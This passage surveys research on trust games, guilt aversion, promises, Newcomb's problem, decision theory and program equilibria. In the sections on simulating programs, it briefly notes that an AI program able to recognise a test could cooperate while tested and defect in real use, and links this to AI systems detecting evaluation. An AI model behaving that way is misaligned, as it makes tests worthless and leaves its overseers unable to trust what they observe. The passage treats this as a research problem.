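Trustees who could see the amount sent almost always rewarded full trust and almost never rewarded partial trust. Five of the 20 trustees in the last row had received nothing, so they had nothing to share. A trustor who sent everything in the sequential game got back about $13.60 on average. In the simultaneous game, where 27% of trustees returned half, she could expect about $4 back.

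Servátka and colleagues explain this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. A trustor who sends all her money shows that she expects a fair split, because otherwise she would have kept it. A guilt-prone trustee infers her expectation from the amount and returns enough to meet it. Trustors seem to have anticipated this, since they sent more when the trustee could see.

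The evidence for the last step is weak. Trustees who returned half had guessed, on average, that trustors put the chance of a fair split at 54%, while those who returned nothing had guessed 47%. But they made these guesses before they saw the transfer, so the experiment did not measure what they inferred from it. A trustee who simply likes to repay generosity would also reward a full transfer and ignore a small one.

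In the simultaneous treatment, trustees were unsure whether the trustor had sent everything, a little or nothing. The comparison is therefore between seeing trust and being unsure of it, and it does not show how trustees would have responded to full trust that they had inferred with certainty.

### Does the trustee care what others will learn about him?

Until now, the trustee has drawn the inferences. In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich (2009) gave trustors something to draw inferences from. Both players could gain or lose points worth a pound each. If the trustor didn't invest, she got 2 points and the trustee got 0. If she invested, they got 4 each if he split the proceeds, but she got 0 and he got 8 if he kept them. She should invest if the chance of a split is above one half.

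The 240 participants, mostly students in London and Exeter, first played five rounds of this game. They then played ten more in one of four treatments. Trustors received no information, a message from the trustee announcing "Keep" or "Split", a report of his most recent actual decision, or both. The computer matched people with new partners after every round, and everybody knew when the last round would be. The figures for the ten later rounds were:

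| What the trustor received | Trustors who invested | Trustees who split when trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% |
| A message | 41% | 40% |
| The trustee's last decision | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

Showing one past decision doubled the rate at which trustees split, while the message made almost no difference. With a record, 82% of trustees split, so investing earned about 3.3 points on average, compared with 2 for not investing.

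The trustor deciding whether to invest could not see what the trustee was about to do, but the next trustor could see what the trustee had done, and trustees behaved accordingly. They split 80–90% of the time for most of the later rounds. In the last one or two, they split about as often as trustees without a record, because by the final round there was no future trustor to impress.

Trustors used the record as evidence. They invested 83% of the time after seeing that the trustee had split last time, and only 18% after seeing that he had kept everything. Investment dropped sharply in the last round, though a past split should have counted for as much then as before if trustors had only wanted to reward good conduct. A trustee may split because of his character or because he wants to be trusted again, and in the last round only his character gives him a reason to do so. Some trustors still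 invested, perhaps to reward him or because they had not noticed that his incentives had changed.

Bracht and Feltovich offer two explanations, which their data cannot separate. In the first, from Kreps and colleagues, selfish trustees imitate the few who prefer to split. The second is that people don't reason far enough ahead. If everyone were known to be selfish, all trustees would keep the money in the last round whatever they had done before. A good record would then be worthless in the round before that, and so on back to the start. Without a record, a trustor only has to think one step ahead in each round, but with a record she has to carry this reasoning through all ten rounds.

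### Hiding the action behind a die

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) uses a game in which it is hard for the trustor to find out what the trustee did, even afterwards. If she stays out, both get $5. If she opts in, he can take $14 and leave her nothing, or accept $10 and have a die rolled for her. The die gives her $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, so her expected payoff from a roll is $10. She should opt in if she thinks he is more likely than not to choose the roll.

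Charness and Dufwenberg added the die because a player's payoff can reveal the other player's action. If the truster got nothing only when the trustee refused to roll, she could infer his choice from her earnings. Because a roll could also leave her with nothing, a trustee who refused could hope that she would blame bad luck. The experimenters also rolled a die for every trustee, so nobody in the room could identify those who had refused.

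Even so, 20 of 45 trustees (44%) chose to roll when no messages were allowed. The die gave the others only partial cover. At that rate, a trustor who opted in and got nothing should have been

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.44 × 1/6) ≈ 88%

sure that the trustee had refused. A trustor who got $12 knew for certain that he had rolled. The experiment had no version with a visible choice, so it does not measure how much the cover mattered. Charness and Dufwenberg themselves wonder whether a trustee would feel worse about refusing if he knew that she would find out.

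Trustees also had to choose without knowing whether the trustor had opted in. This is less of an obstacle than in the simultaneous game of Servátka and colleagues, because the trustor could only trust fully or not at all. The trustee could therefore reason that his choice would count only if she had trusted him.

### What a promise changes

When Charness and Dufwenberg let trustees write a message before the trustor decided, 28 of 42 trustees (67%) chose to roll, and the share of trustors who opted in rose from 56% to 74%. Trustees' messages also roughly doubled both rates in a harder version, where staying out paid each player $7. Messages from trustors had no significant effect.

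Most of the successful messages contained promises. Across both versions, 38 of the 48 trustees who promised to roll did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise. Trustors opted in 79% of the time after a promise and 37% otherwise. Some of the difference in trustees' roll rates may be due to sorting, because a trustee who already means to roll has no reason to withhold a promise. But sorting cannot explain why more trustees rolled in the groups that could write messages.

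Guilt aversion offers an explanation. Let τ be the trustee's estimate of the probability that the trustor gives to his rolling, and γ his sensitivity to guilt. If he refuses, he thinks she will get 10τ dollars less than she expected, so he rolls when

14 − γ × 10τ < 10, which means γτ > 0.4.

A trustee with γ = 0.6 rolls if he thinks the trustor gives rolling a probability τ above two-thirds. If she believes his promise to roll, τ rises, which gives him a reason to keep it. Unlike the selfish trustee, who didn't need to know anything about the trustor, he needs to know how likely she thinks he is to roll.

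The trustees' guesses fit this account. In the first version with messages, trustees who rolled guessed on average that trustors who opted in expected 73% of trustees to roll. Trustees who refused guessed 45%. It is less clear whether the guesses influenced the choices or the choices influenced the guesses. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, so a trustee who has decided to roll may conclude that most trustees will, and that trustors expect it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, ran an experiment to separate the possible reasons for keeping a promise and found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promising. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep a promise for its own sake. If so, the trustee only has to know that he gave his word, and the trustor has to know whether the trustee is someone who keeps his word.

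The messages that failed in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment were a choice between two words on a screen. Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees wrote freely on paper, and some gave reasons or made jokes. Bracht and Feltovich note the same pattern in earlier studies, where open conversation usually increased cooperation and fixed, anonymous messages did little. A selfish trustee could lie as easily in either form, so the difference must come from how messages affect people who are not purely selfish.

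### Showing the trustor what the trustee wants

In *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024) tried to let the trustor know the trustee's real preferences, as theory usually assumes she does. In their game, each player gets €1 if the trustor dissolves the partnership. If she continues it, the trustee can either split €4 equally with her or keep it all.

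The 320 participants were students at Bocconi University in Milan. In the main treatment, each trustee filled in a questionnaire that asked him to imagine he had taken the €4. He stated how much he would give back if the trustor had put the chance of his sharing at 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. A guilt-prone trustee gives back more when the trustor expected more. A trustee who repays kindness may do the opposite, because trusting him is kinder if she expected little in return. Guilt was the stronger motive for more than half of the trustees, and reciprocity for 16%.

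The experimenters then showed the answers to the trustor, and both players knew this before they played. Trustors continued the partnership 50 percentage points more often with trustees whose answers showed strong guilt than with the others. These trustees also shared 46 points more often. The correlation between the two players' choices was 0.35, compared with practically zero (−0.02) in the groups without disclosure, as expected when strangers know nothing about each other.

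Disclosure had a clearer effect on trustors than on trustees. Trustors paired with strongly guilt-prone trustees continued 59 percentage points more often than those in similar pairs without disclosure. The trustees in these pairs shared 23 percentage points more often, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.089). Guilt aversion predicts such an increase, because a trustee who knows that the trustor has read his answers has reason to think she expects him to share. If he cared only about how the money was divided, showing her his answers would not change what he did.

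The trustor still observed only the trustee's answers and had to infer his preferences from them. The answers were informative partly because trustees gave them without knowing that they would play the game again with the person who read them. A selfish trustee who expected this would have had good reason to present himself as guilt-prone, and his answers would have been no more reliable than a non-binding promise.

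## Can predicting or simulating a player replace observing them?

Some evidence about a trustee, such as an involuntary facial expression or the code of a program that will make the choice, is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. This evidence may let a trustor predict what the trustee will do.

### Reading a disposition

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in 1984, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a man is lost in the desert and almost out of water when a driver stops. She is entirely selfish and very good at detecting lies, and she will take him to town only if he promises to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. He values his life at $1,000,000, but once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. If he expects to refuse, she can see it in his face and will leave him behind.

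The driver is the trustor here. She can't observe the payment because it lies in the future, but the man's disposition to pay or refuse affects both his face now and his action later:

```
        disposition
         /       \
        v         v
  prediction    action
         \       /
          v     v
          payoffs
```

No arrow runs from the man's action to the driver's prediction. She is in the same position as player 2 reading player 1's written plan. If a thief steals the man's wallet at the edge of town, he won't pay, even though his face in the desert showed that he meant to. Her prediction would be the same either way, so it fails the deviation test for his action. But it would have changed if his disposition had, because a man who meant to cheat her would have looked different. She observes evidence of his strategy and infers his action from it.

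An honest man does better than a dishonest one even if she reads people only slightly better than chance. Suppose she reads people correctly with probability r, whether or not they would pay. A man who would pay expects r × $999,000, and a man who would refuse expects (1 − r) × $1,000,000. The man who would pay does better if r is above about 50.03%.

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) illustrates it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. A "straightforward maximiser" always defects, while a "constrained maximiser" cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. If players can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 2 each and players in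 any other pair get 1 each, so it is an equilibrium for both players to be constrained maximisers.

Gauthier thought that real people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. How accurate the reading has to be depends on who else is around. Suppose that each player reads the other correctly with probability r, independently, and that a share c of the population is constrained. A constrained maximiser then gets c + r on average, and a straightforward one gets 1 + 2c(1 − r). Being constrained pays if

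r > (1 + c) / (1 + 2c).

If everybody else is constrained, r has to be above 67%. If half of them are, it has to be above 75%, and if only a tenth are, above 92%.

Wärneryd doubts that evolution would make people readable in this way. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector who grew one would do better than the cooperators. The hitchhiker has the same incentive to learn to lie without showing it.

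### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem asks whether someone whose choice has been predicted should take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. The causal structure is the same as in the hitchhiker problem. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem in 1969, found two seemingly valid arguments with opposite conclusions.

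A causal decision theorist chooses the action with the best effects. In the graph, this means intervening on the action, which deletes the arrow from the disposition. The probability p that the closed box is full is then the same for both choices. Taking one box gives p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both gives $1,000 more. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise her to take both, whatever it contained. People who take one box tend to leave richer, but a causal decision theorist can reply that they were offered more, and that leaving the $1,000 behind cannot fill an empty box.

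An evidential decision theorist chooses the action that would be the best news. She conditions on her action as she would on any other fact, rather than intervening on it. Her action is evidence about her disposition, which is evidence about the prediction. Taking one box therefore gives an expected $990,000, while taking both gives $11,000. Anybody who had watched the earlier games would bet on these figures, and she has no obvious reason to think she is an exception. She would still take one box if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

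But good news is not always worth pursuing. In an example from Arbital, a parasite makes people fonder of cats, so petting a cat is evidence of infection. Suppose an evidential decision theorist values petting a cat she knows is healthy at $1 and being uninfected at $100, and petting the cat would raise her estimated chance of infection from 10% to 20%. She seems to lose $9 in expectation by petting it ($81 instead of $90), even though petting it can't infect her. Evidential theorists often reply that she already knows how fond of cats she is, so petting one gives her no further evidence of infection. That reply works only if she can detect her fondness before she acts.

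A third view is that she should choose the disposition itself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that a person treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would give the best result. If the predictor's prediction depends on the same function, choosing its output determines both the prediction and the action. In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, a functional decision theorist intervenes on the decision rule, leaving the arrows from the rule to the action and the prediction in place.

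The views also differ when the person can already see what the predictor has done. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box if it expects her to take only that box when she sees the money in it. The hitchhiker who has reached town is in a similar position, since he already knows the driver trusted him.

| | Newcomb's problem | The million is visible | Hitchhiker in town |
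|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist | Takes both | Takes both | Refuses |
| Evidential decision theorist | Takes one | Takes both | Refuses |
| Functional decision theorist | Takes one | Takes one | Pays |

Once an evidential theorist has seen the million, her action gives her no further evidence about it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the functional theorist answers differently because she refuses to condition on what she sees. She chooses the rule that is best on average over everything she might have seen.

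The case for paying the driver is that only people who pay get to town, and the case against is that the man is already there and is $1,000 better off if he refuses. A causal decision theorist can agree that in the desert he should want to be someone who pays, and should bind himself to pay if he can. But if he reaches town without having bound himself, she thinks he has no reason to pay. The disagreement is partly about whether he can still depart from the disposition that the driver read. He could be trustworthy in the desert and still refuse in town if he can change his mind after the driver reads his face, but not if what she read there fully determines his decision.

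Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, asks how the predictor could work. A real predictor could use statistical patterns in people's histories to predict well enough for the evidential argument to apply. Participants would have plenty of time to think after the boxes were filled, and could reach a new conclusion. Neal argues that they should take both boxes.

Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists believe, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she wants the real participant to have the money either way, taking one box has better effects on average as long as she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation. A causal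 decision theorist should therefore take one box too. The causal graph has changed, because the predictor now observes one run of the decision and uses it to predict another.

### Paying to simulate the trustee

People can't yet simulate each other, but they can simulate a player that is a program by running it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In their main example, a company offers a customer an AI system to manage her savings, and she can pay a programmer to test it in a sandbox first. The paper assumes that the AI either can't tell whether it has been simulated or can't act on that knowledge.

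In the earlier trust game, cooperation gives each side 20 and defection moves 100 from the trustor to the trustee. The trustee submits a program, and the trustor can trust it blindly, walk out, or pay 2 to simulate it. If she simulates it, she trusts the program only if it will cooperate.

She can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, the trustee would always submit a cooperative program, and she could then save the fee by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, he would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both randomise. Let d be the probability that the program defects and s the probability that she simulates. She must get the same from trusting blindly, on the left, as from simulating, on the right:

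20 − 120d = 18 − 20d, which gives d = 2%.

The trustee gets 20 from cooperating, whether or not she simulates. He gets 100 from defecting if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates:

20 = 100(1 − s), which gives s = 80%.

The trustor therefore simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly otherwise. Her expected payoff is 17.6 and the trustee's is 20. Out of 1,000 programs, 20 would defect. She would catch 16 of them and trust the other 4.

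Both players do almost as well as they would under reliable cooperation. The trustor's calculation resembles that of a follower who gives up some payoff to see what the leader has done, except that the trustor is learning about an action nobody has taken yet.

Halving the simulation fee to 1 halves the trustee's defection rate to 1%. A lower fee doesn't make the trustor simulate more often, because the 80% simulation rate comes from the trustee's payoffs, which don't depend on the fee. If the fee is above about 16.7, the trustor would do better to walk out, and this equilibrium disappears.

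Even when simulating takes only 2 from the trustor's payoff, cooperation isn't guaranteed. In another equilibrium, the trustor walks out without simulating and the trustee defects at least 90% of the time. With at most a 10% chance of finding a cooperative program, simulating would earn the trustor no more than 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0. The trustee has no reason to improve the program because she never trusts it. Both get 0, as they do when simulation isn't available.

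Kovařík and colleagues study a broad class of trust games, in which both players would gain if the trustee could visibly commit to an action. They prove that simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in these games, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The theorem also requires that whenever several responses are equally good for the trustor, they are equally good for the trustee.

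These results assume perfect simulation, but the cooperative equilibrium can survive some errors. If the simulation reports the wrong action 10% of the time, the trustor has to simulate about 91% of the time, and the trustee defects about 4.3% of the time. The expected payoffs fall to about 14.8 for the trustor and 18.2 for the trustee. Once the error rate exceeds one in six, the trustee does better by defecting than by cooperating even if the trustor always simulates, and the equilibrium breaks down.

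The simulation also has to run the same program that later makes the choice. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the trustee might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it. Either way, the test would no longer be reliable evidence of what he will do. A program that can recognise a test could also cooperate during the test and defect in the real game.

Being easy to predict can also prevent cooperation. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second person protects the profits with a four-letter password. The first could steal the money by guessing it, but a wrong guess means prison. Without simulation, they start the business and the first person doesn't try to guess. If the first person can easily simulate the second, they could find out the password in advance, so the second refuses to take part.

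### Learning only the odds

A program can also randomise in a way that nobody can predict. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) distinguish learning the program's action from learning only the odds of each action. If a program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, knowing the odds doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can predict the program's random numbers wins every time.

In the trust game, this difference removes the benefit of simulation. Suppose the trustee is about to submit a program that always cooperates. He could submit one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, and a trustor who simulated it would still trust it. He could go down to 85%, where her expected gain from trusting is 2, just enough to cover the fee. But by the time she decides whether to trust, she has already paid the fee and can't get it back. So he can go down to 5/6, or about 83.3%, where trusting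 is worth exactly 0 to her. (The paper assumes that she trusts when she is indifferent. Otherwise, he could make the program very slightly more cooperative.)

The trustee expects about 33.3 when the other player trusts such a program, compared with 20 from full cooperation. He gains by lowering the odds that he cooperates, whether she simulates or trusts blindly. She foresees that simulating will never reveal a program worth more than 0 to her, so she never pays the fee to simulate. Without simulation, the trustee defects if trusted, so she walks out in every equilibrium.

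Kovařík and colleagues extend this to games in which the simulated player sees the other player's action before responding, provided that he never picks a response when another would be better for both. He can then respond harshly to every action except the one he wants her to take, and leave her with no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway.

The benefit returns if the trustor can also trust the program partially and the program can't observe how much she trusts it. Suppose that under partial trust, each side gets 10 if the program cooperates, but she loses 25 and he gains 25 if it defects. If the program cooperates only 5/6 of the time, she now chooses partial trust over full trust. To earn full trust, he has to raise that probability to 75/85, or about 88%, where she expects about 5.9 from either level.

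With a fee of 2, there is an equilibrium in which he submits this program 92% of the time and a program that always defects the other 8%. She simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts him partially. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and his is about 17.2. By simulating, she learns which program she faces, but she still can't predict the better program's individual choices.

Learning only the odds can also be better than learning the action. If a program chooses the password at random, somebody who learns only the odds still can't guess it, so the business can go ahead.

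### When both sides try to read each other

Wärneryd shows that two players can't both observe each other's complete strategies if every possible strategy is allowed. A strategy must give an action for everything the player might observe, so a player who observes her opponent's strategy needs a response to every strategy he could have.

Gauthier's game has two dispositions, constrained and straightforward, but there are four ways to respond to them by cooperating or defecting. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to respond to those four, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to respond to those 16. No list of strategies is complete, because for any list we can define a new strategy that responds to each strategy on it by doing the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. The new strategy differs from each listed strategy in how it responds to that strategy, so it isn't on the list.

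Wärneryd avoids the problem by letting players observe only which of a few classes a strategy belongs to. With two classes and two actions, each player has four strategies. Suppose the first class contains the strategies that cooperate with members of that class, and the second contains the rest. If both players cooperate with the first class and defect against the second, each gets 2, and switching to a strategy in the second class would give a player only 1. Each player only needs to know how the other would treat a cooperator.

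Computer programs avoid the problem in a different way, because not every conceivable rule can be written as a program. But two programs that each wait for the other's output may never finish. Demski's *Logical Time* offers an informal way to think about this. If a chess player imagines a line of play, sees that it loses and chooses another move, her real move is logically later than the imagined game because the move depends on that game. Similarly, someone who predicts an action tries to be logically later than the action, even if the prediction happens earlier in time.

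Two players who try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, and in a simple sequence only one of them can be. Being later isn't always an advantage. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver would rather be earlier, so that the other has to respond to their decision. A predictor who doesn't carry out the whole computation can still be early, but loses some accuracy. Demski presents logical time as an intuition and warns against taking it too seriously. Theories of how programs can read each other need a more exact way to end the regress.

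### Programs that read each other

The simplest way is to compare the text of the two programs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can cooperate if its opponent is an exact copy and defect otherwise. Two copies then cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. But even one harmless difference in the code makes both programs defect.

A program can instead simulate its opponent, as long as it sometimes acts without simulating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an earlier program by Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program cooperates unconditionally, and every program before it in the chain copies that cooperation.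 If ε is 5%, the average chain contains 19 simulations. With Wärneryd's payoffs, a program that always defects against this one gets 1.1 on average, compared with 2 from cooperating.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations could multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so every chain of simulations ends. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that comparing program texts can.

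A third kind of program looks for a proof. DupocBot, discussed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot may seem unable to cooperate, because each would first have to prove that the other had found a proof, and so on.

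Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, provides a way out. If a suitable formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is "both copies cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it can also prove P. Both copies then find the proof and cooperate, as long as the length limit is large enough.

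Duclaux and colleagues also show what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code produces the other. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would need a proof that the defector will cooperate, which is false. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot is exploited because it doesn't find a proof of the defection in time.

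These programs have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial access. A player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with another that looks the same to her opponent but takes whichever action she likes. If both players can do this, the equilibria without randomising have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning about a program supports cooperation only if what a player learns would change if the program behaved differently.

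Testing can fail this condition. If a player sees only how a program responds to certain test inputs, someone can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with the concern that AI systems may recognise when people are evaluating them. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater.

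Reading code is also difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models have since made reading code easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

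Glass uses strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. One player decides whether to split a sum of money equally with another or keep it all, and can base the decision on the other's strategy. A language model reads both strategies and applies the deciding player's. In a tournament of nine strategies, each playing both roles, the winner was "share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy". Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last.

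The winning rule doesn't determine what should happen when both players use it. If both share, each has followed the rule, and the same is true if both take. Neither player can find out which will happen by reading the other's strategy. In Glass's tournament, the language model selected sharing.

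## Do people treat what they infer like what they see?

Players in game models draw every inference open to them, whether they read each other's code or reason from payoffs. If the second mover can't see the first mover's action, it doesn't matter in these models that the action has already happened. Players also draw the same conclusions from a hypothetical action as they would from seeing it. People in experiments depart from both principles. Some behave as if they could see an unseen action. Others miss a conclusion when an action is hypothetical but reach it easily once they see the action.

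### Moving first in secret

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, based it on what players have seen and treated the order of moves in time as irrelevant, as Rapoport (1997) recounts in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*.

In *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (1997) describes evidence that the order in time matters too. It comes from the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. Row's payoff comes first:

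| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |
| **Row plays B** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Row prefers the equilibrium in which she plays B and Column plays A, and Column prefers the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each plays B 75% of the time and has an expected payoff of only 1.5. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had people play this game with simultaneous moves and with Row moving first. When Row moved first, Column knew that she had moved but not what she had played.

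| | Row plays B | Column plays A |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 62% | 35% |
| Row moves first, unseen | 88% | 70% |

At these rates, a random pair coordinates 46% of the time when the moves are simultaneous and 65% when Row goes first. Row's average payoff rises from 1.8 to 3.8, while Column's falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Camerer called the effect *virtual observability*, because knowing that others have already moved seems to be "cognitively similar to having observed what they did".

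But these results don't require either player to make a mistake. Column does better with A whenever Row plays B more than 75% of the time, and here Row plays it 88% of the time. The order of moves may simply help the players settle on one of the equilibria. Column gets no information about Row's action, so if Row slipped and played A, Column would still play A and both would get nothing.

In *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, the economist Peter Hammond (2007) explains how rational players could reach this outcome. Suppose that Row could send Column a message after moving. The only credible message would be that she has played B, since that leads to the equilibrium she likes best. Both players can work this out in advance, so she doesn't need to send it. Hammond adds that such tacit communication makes a hidden move as good as a visible one only in rather special games.

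### Is timing really the cause?

In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) looked for an effect of timing that a preference for the first mover's favourite equilibrium could not explain. They also turned virtual observability into a rule for choosing among equilibria, in which players pretend that every earlier move is visible and find the subgame perfect equilibrium. If that outcome is also an equilibrium of the actual game, the players should choose it. Otherwise, timing should make no difference.

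In the weak-link game studied by Weber and colleagues, three players each choose an effort from 1 to 7. A player's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with the amount by which her own effort exceeds it. With one set of payoffs, everybody gets 1.30 if all choose 7 and 0.70 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only 0.10. Any common effort level is an equilibrium, and all the players prefer the highest, so the first mover prefers the same equilibrium as the others. Weber and colleagues found that timing affected behaviour in this game and in a bargaining game, "but not substantially".

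Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, argues that even this modest effect had another cause. The groups in the weak-link experiment stayed together and saw the results of every round, and the same person always moved first, so a first mover who chose a high effort in one round gave the others good reason to expect the same in the next. Li repeated the experiment with fixed groups in Shanghai, and average effort was again about one level higher when people moved in order. It was also higher by the same amount when players chose simultaneously and were only labeled "first", "second" and "last".

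When Li shuffled the groups after every round, average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2. That session had only nine participants, and there was no shuffled session with simultaneous moves to compare it with. A simpler game with 42 participants allowed that comparison. People chose the safe, low-paying action 79% of the time when one player moved first and 77% when both moved together, although the rate varied a lot between sessions.

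Repeated leadership can't explain Rapoport's results from a different game. Five people, one after another, each request an amount from a common pool without knowing its size, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 units. If the pool can cover all the requests, everyone gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Forty-five students at the University of Haifa played this game 30 times, with no feedback on what the others did or whether the pool had been large enough. Each knew their place in the order, which changed from round to round, but not the requests made before theirs. The table compares them with students in an earlier experiment who could see those requests.

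| Average request by position | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests hidden | 182 | 164 | 154 | 117 | 121 |
| Earlier requests visible | 205 | 170 | 150 | 115 | 125 |

When requests are hidden, players who maximise their average earnings have only one equilibrium in which they can expect to earn anything, and in it everyone requests about 167. The students instead requested less the later they moved, and they expected the people before them to have requested more. So the order of unseen moves changed their behaviour even though they didn't need it to choose between equilibria. The effect was weaker when everyone knew that the pool held exactly 500 units. Average requests then fell only from 95 to 85, which was not statistically significant.

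### Reasoning as if the other player could see

Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, define a more general version of virtual observability that can change behaviour in games with a single equilibrium. The first mover wrongly believes that the second mover can see the first move and will respond optimally to it. The second mover correctly predicts what someone with this belief will do and responds to that. In causal terms, the first mover reasons from a graph with an information link that the real game lacks.

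In the earlier game between a leader and a follower, both play C and get 6 if the leader's move is hidden. But a leader who imagines that the follower can see his move plays L, as he would if she really could. The follower foresees this and plays F, which gives him 7 and her 2. He doesn't see that he could gain by secretly switching to C, because he thinks she would notice. Under the rule from Weber and colleagues, timing makes no difference here, because L and F are not an equilibrium when the leader's move is hidden.

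Capra and colleagues tested the general version with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California. Each participant played each of four games once and learned the results only after finishing all four.

Two of the games were versions of the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, and each claims compensation of between $4 and $8, in steps of 50 cents. If the claims are equal, both travellers receive that amount. If they differ, the traveller with the lower claim receives that claim plus $1, and the other receives the lower claim minus $1. Each traveller would like to claim slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $4.

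In one version, the travellers claimed simultaneously. In the other, one claimed first and the second claimed without knowing the first amount. A first mover who imagines that the second can see the claim *n* expects to be undercut by 50 cents and to pay the penalty. For any claim above $4, the first mover therefore expects

(n − 0.50) − 1 = n − 1.50.

This is largest at $8, where it comes to $6.50, compared with $4 for claiming $4. General virtual observability therefore predicts that the first mover will claim $8 and the second $7.50. The results went the other way:

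| | Average claim | Share who claimed $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | $5.94 | 26% |
| First movers | $5.57 | 37% |
| Second movers | $6.14 | 15% |

The differences between first and second movers were statistically significant. On average, first movers also claimed 27 cents less than they did in the simultaneous version, while second movers hardly changed their claims.

The other two games were trust games with unseen moves. The trustor could send up to $4, which the experimenters tripled. The trustee, who also had $4, chose how much to send back. If the trustee sent back less than twice the amount the trustor sent, the transfer was void and each player got only $2. The only equilibrium is for both to send nothing.

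If the trustor moves first and imagines that the trustee can see the amount, she expects him to return twice as much as she sends. She therefore gains a dollar for every dollar she sends, and should send all $4. If the trustee moves first, he expects the trustor to send nothing whatever he does, so he returns nothing. In fact, trustors sent $1.94 on average when they moved first and $1.98 when they moved second. Trustees returned $5.52 on average when the trustor moved first and $5.37 when they themselves moved first. Neither difference was significant.

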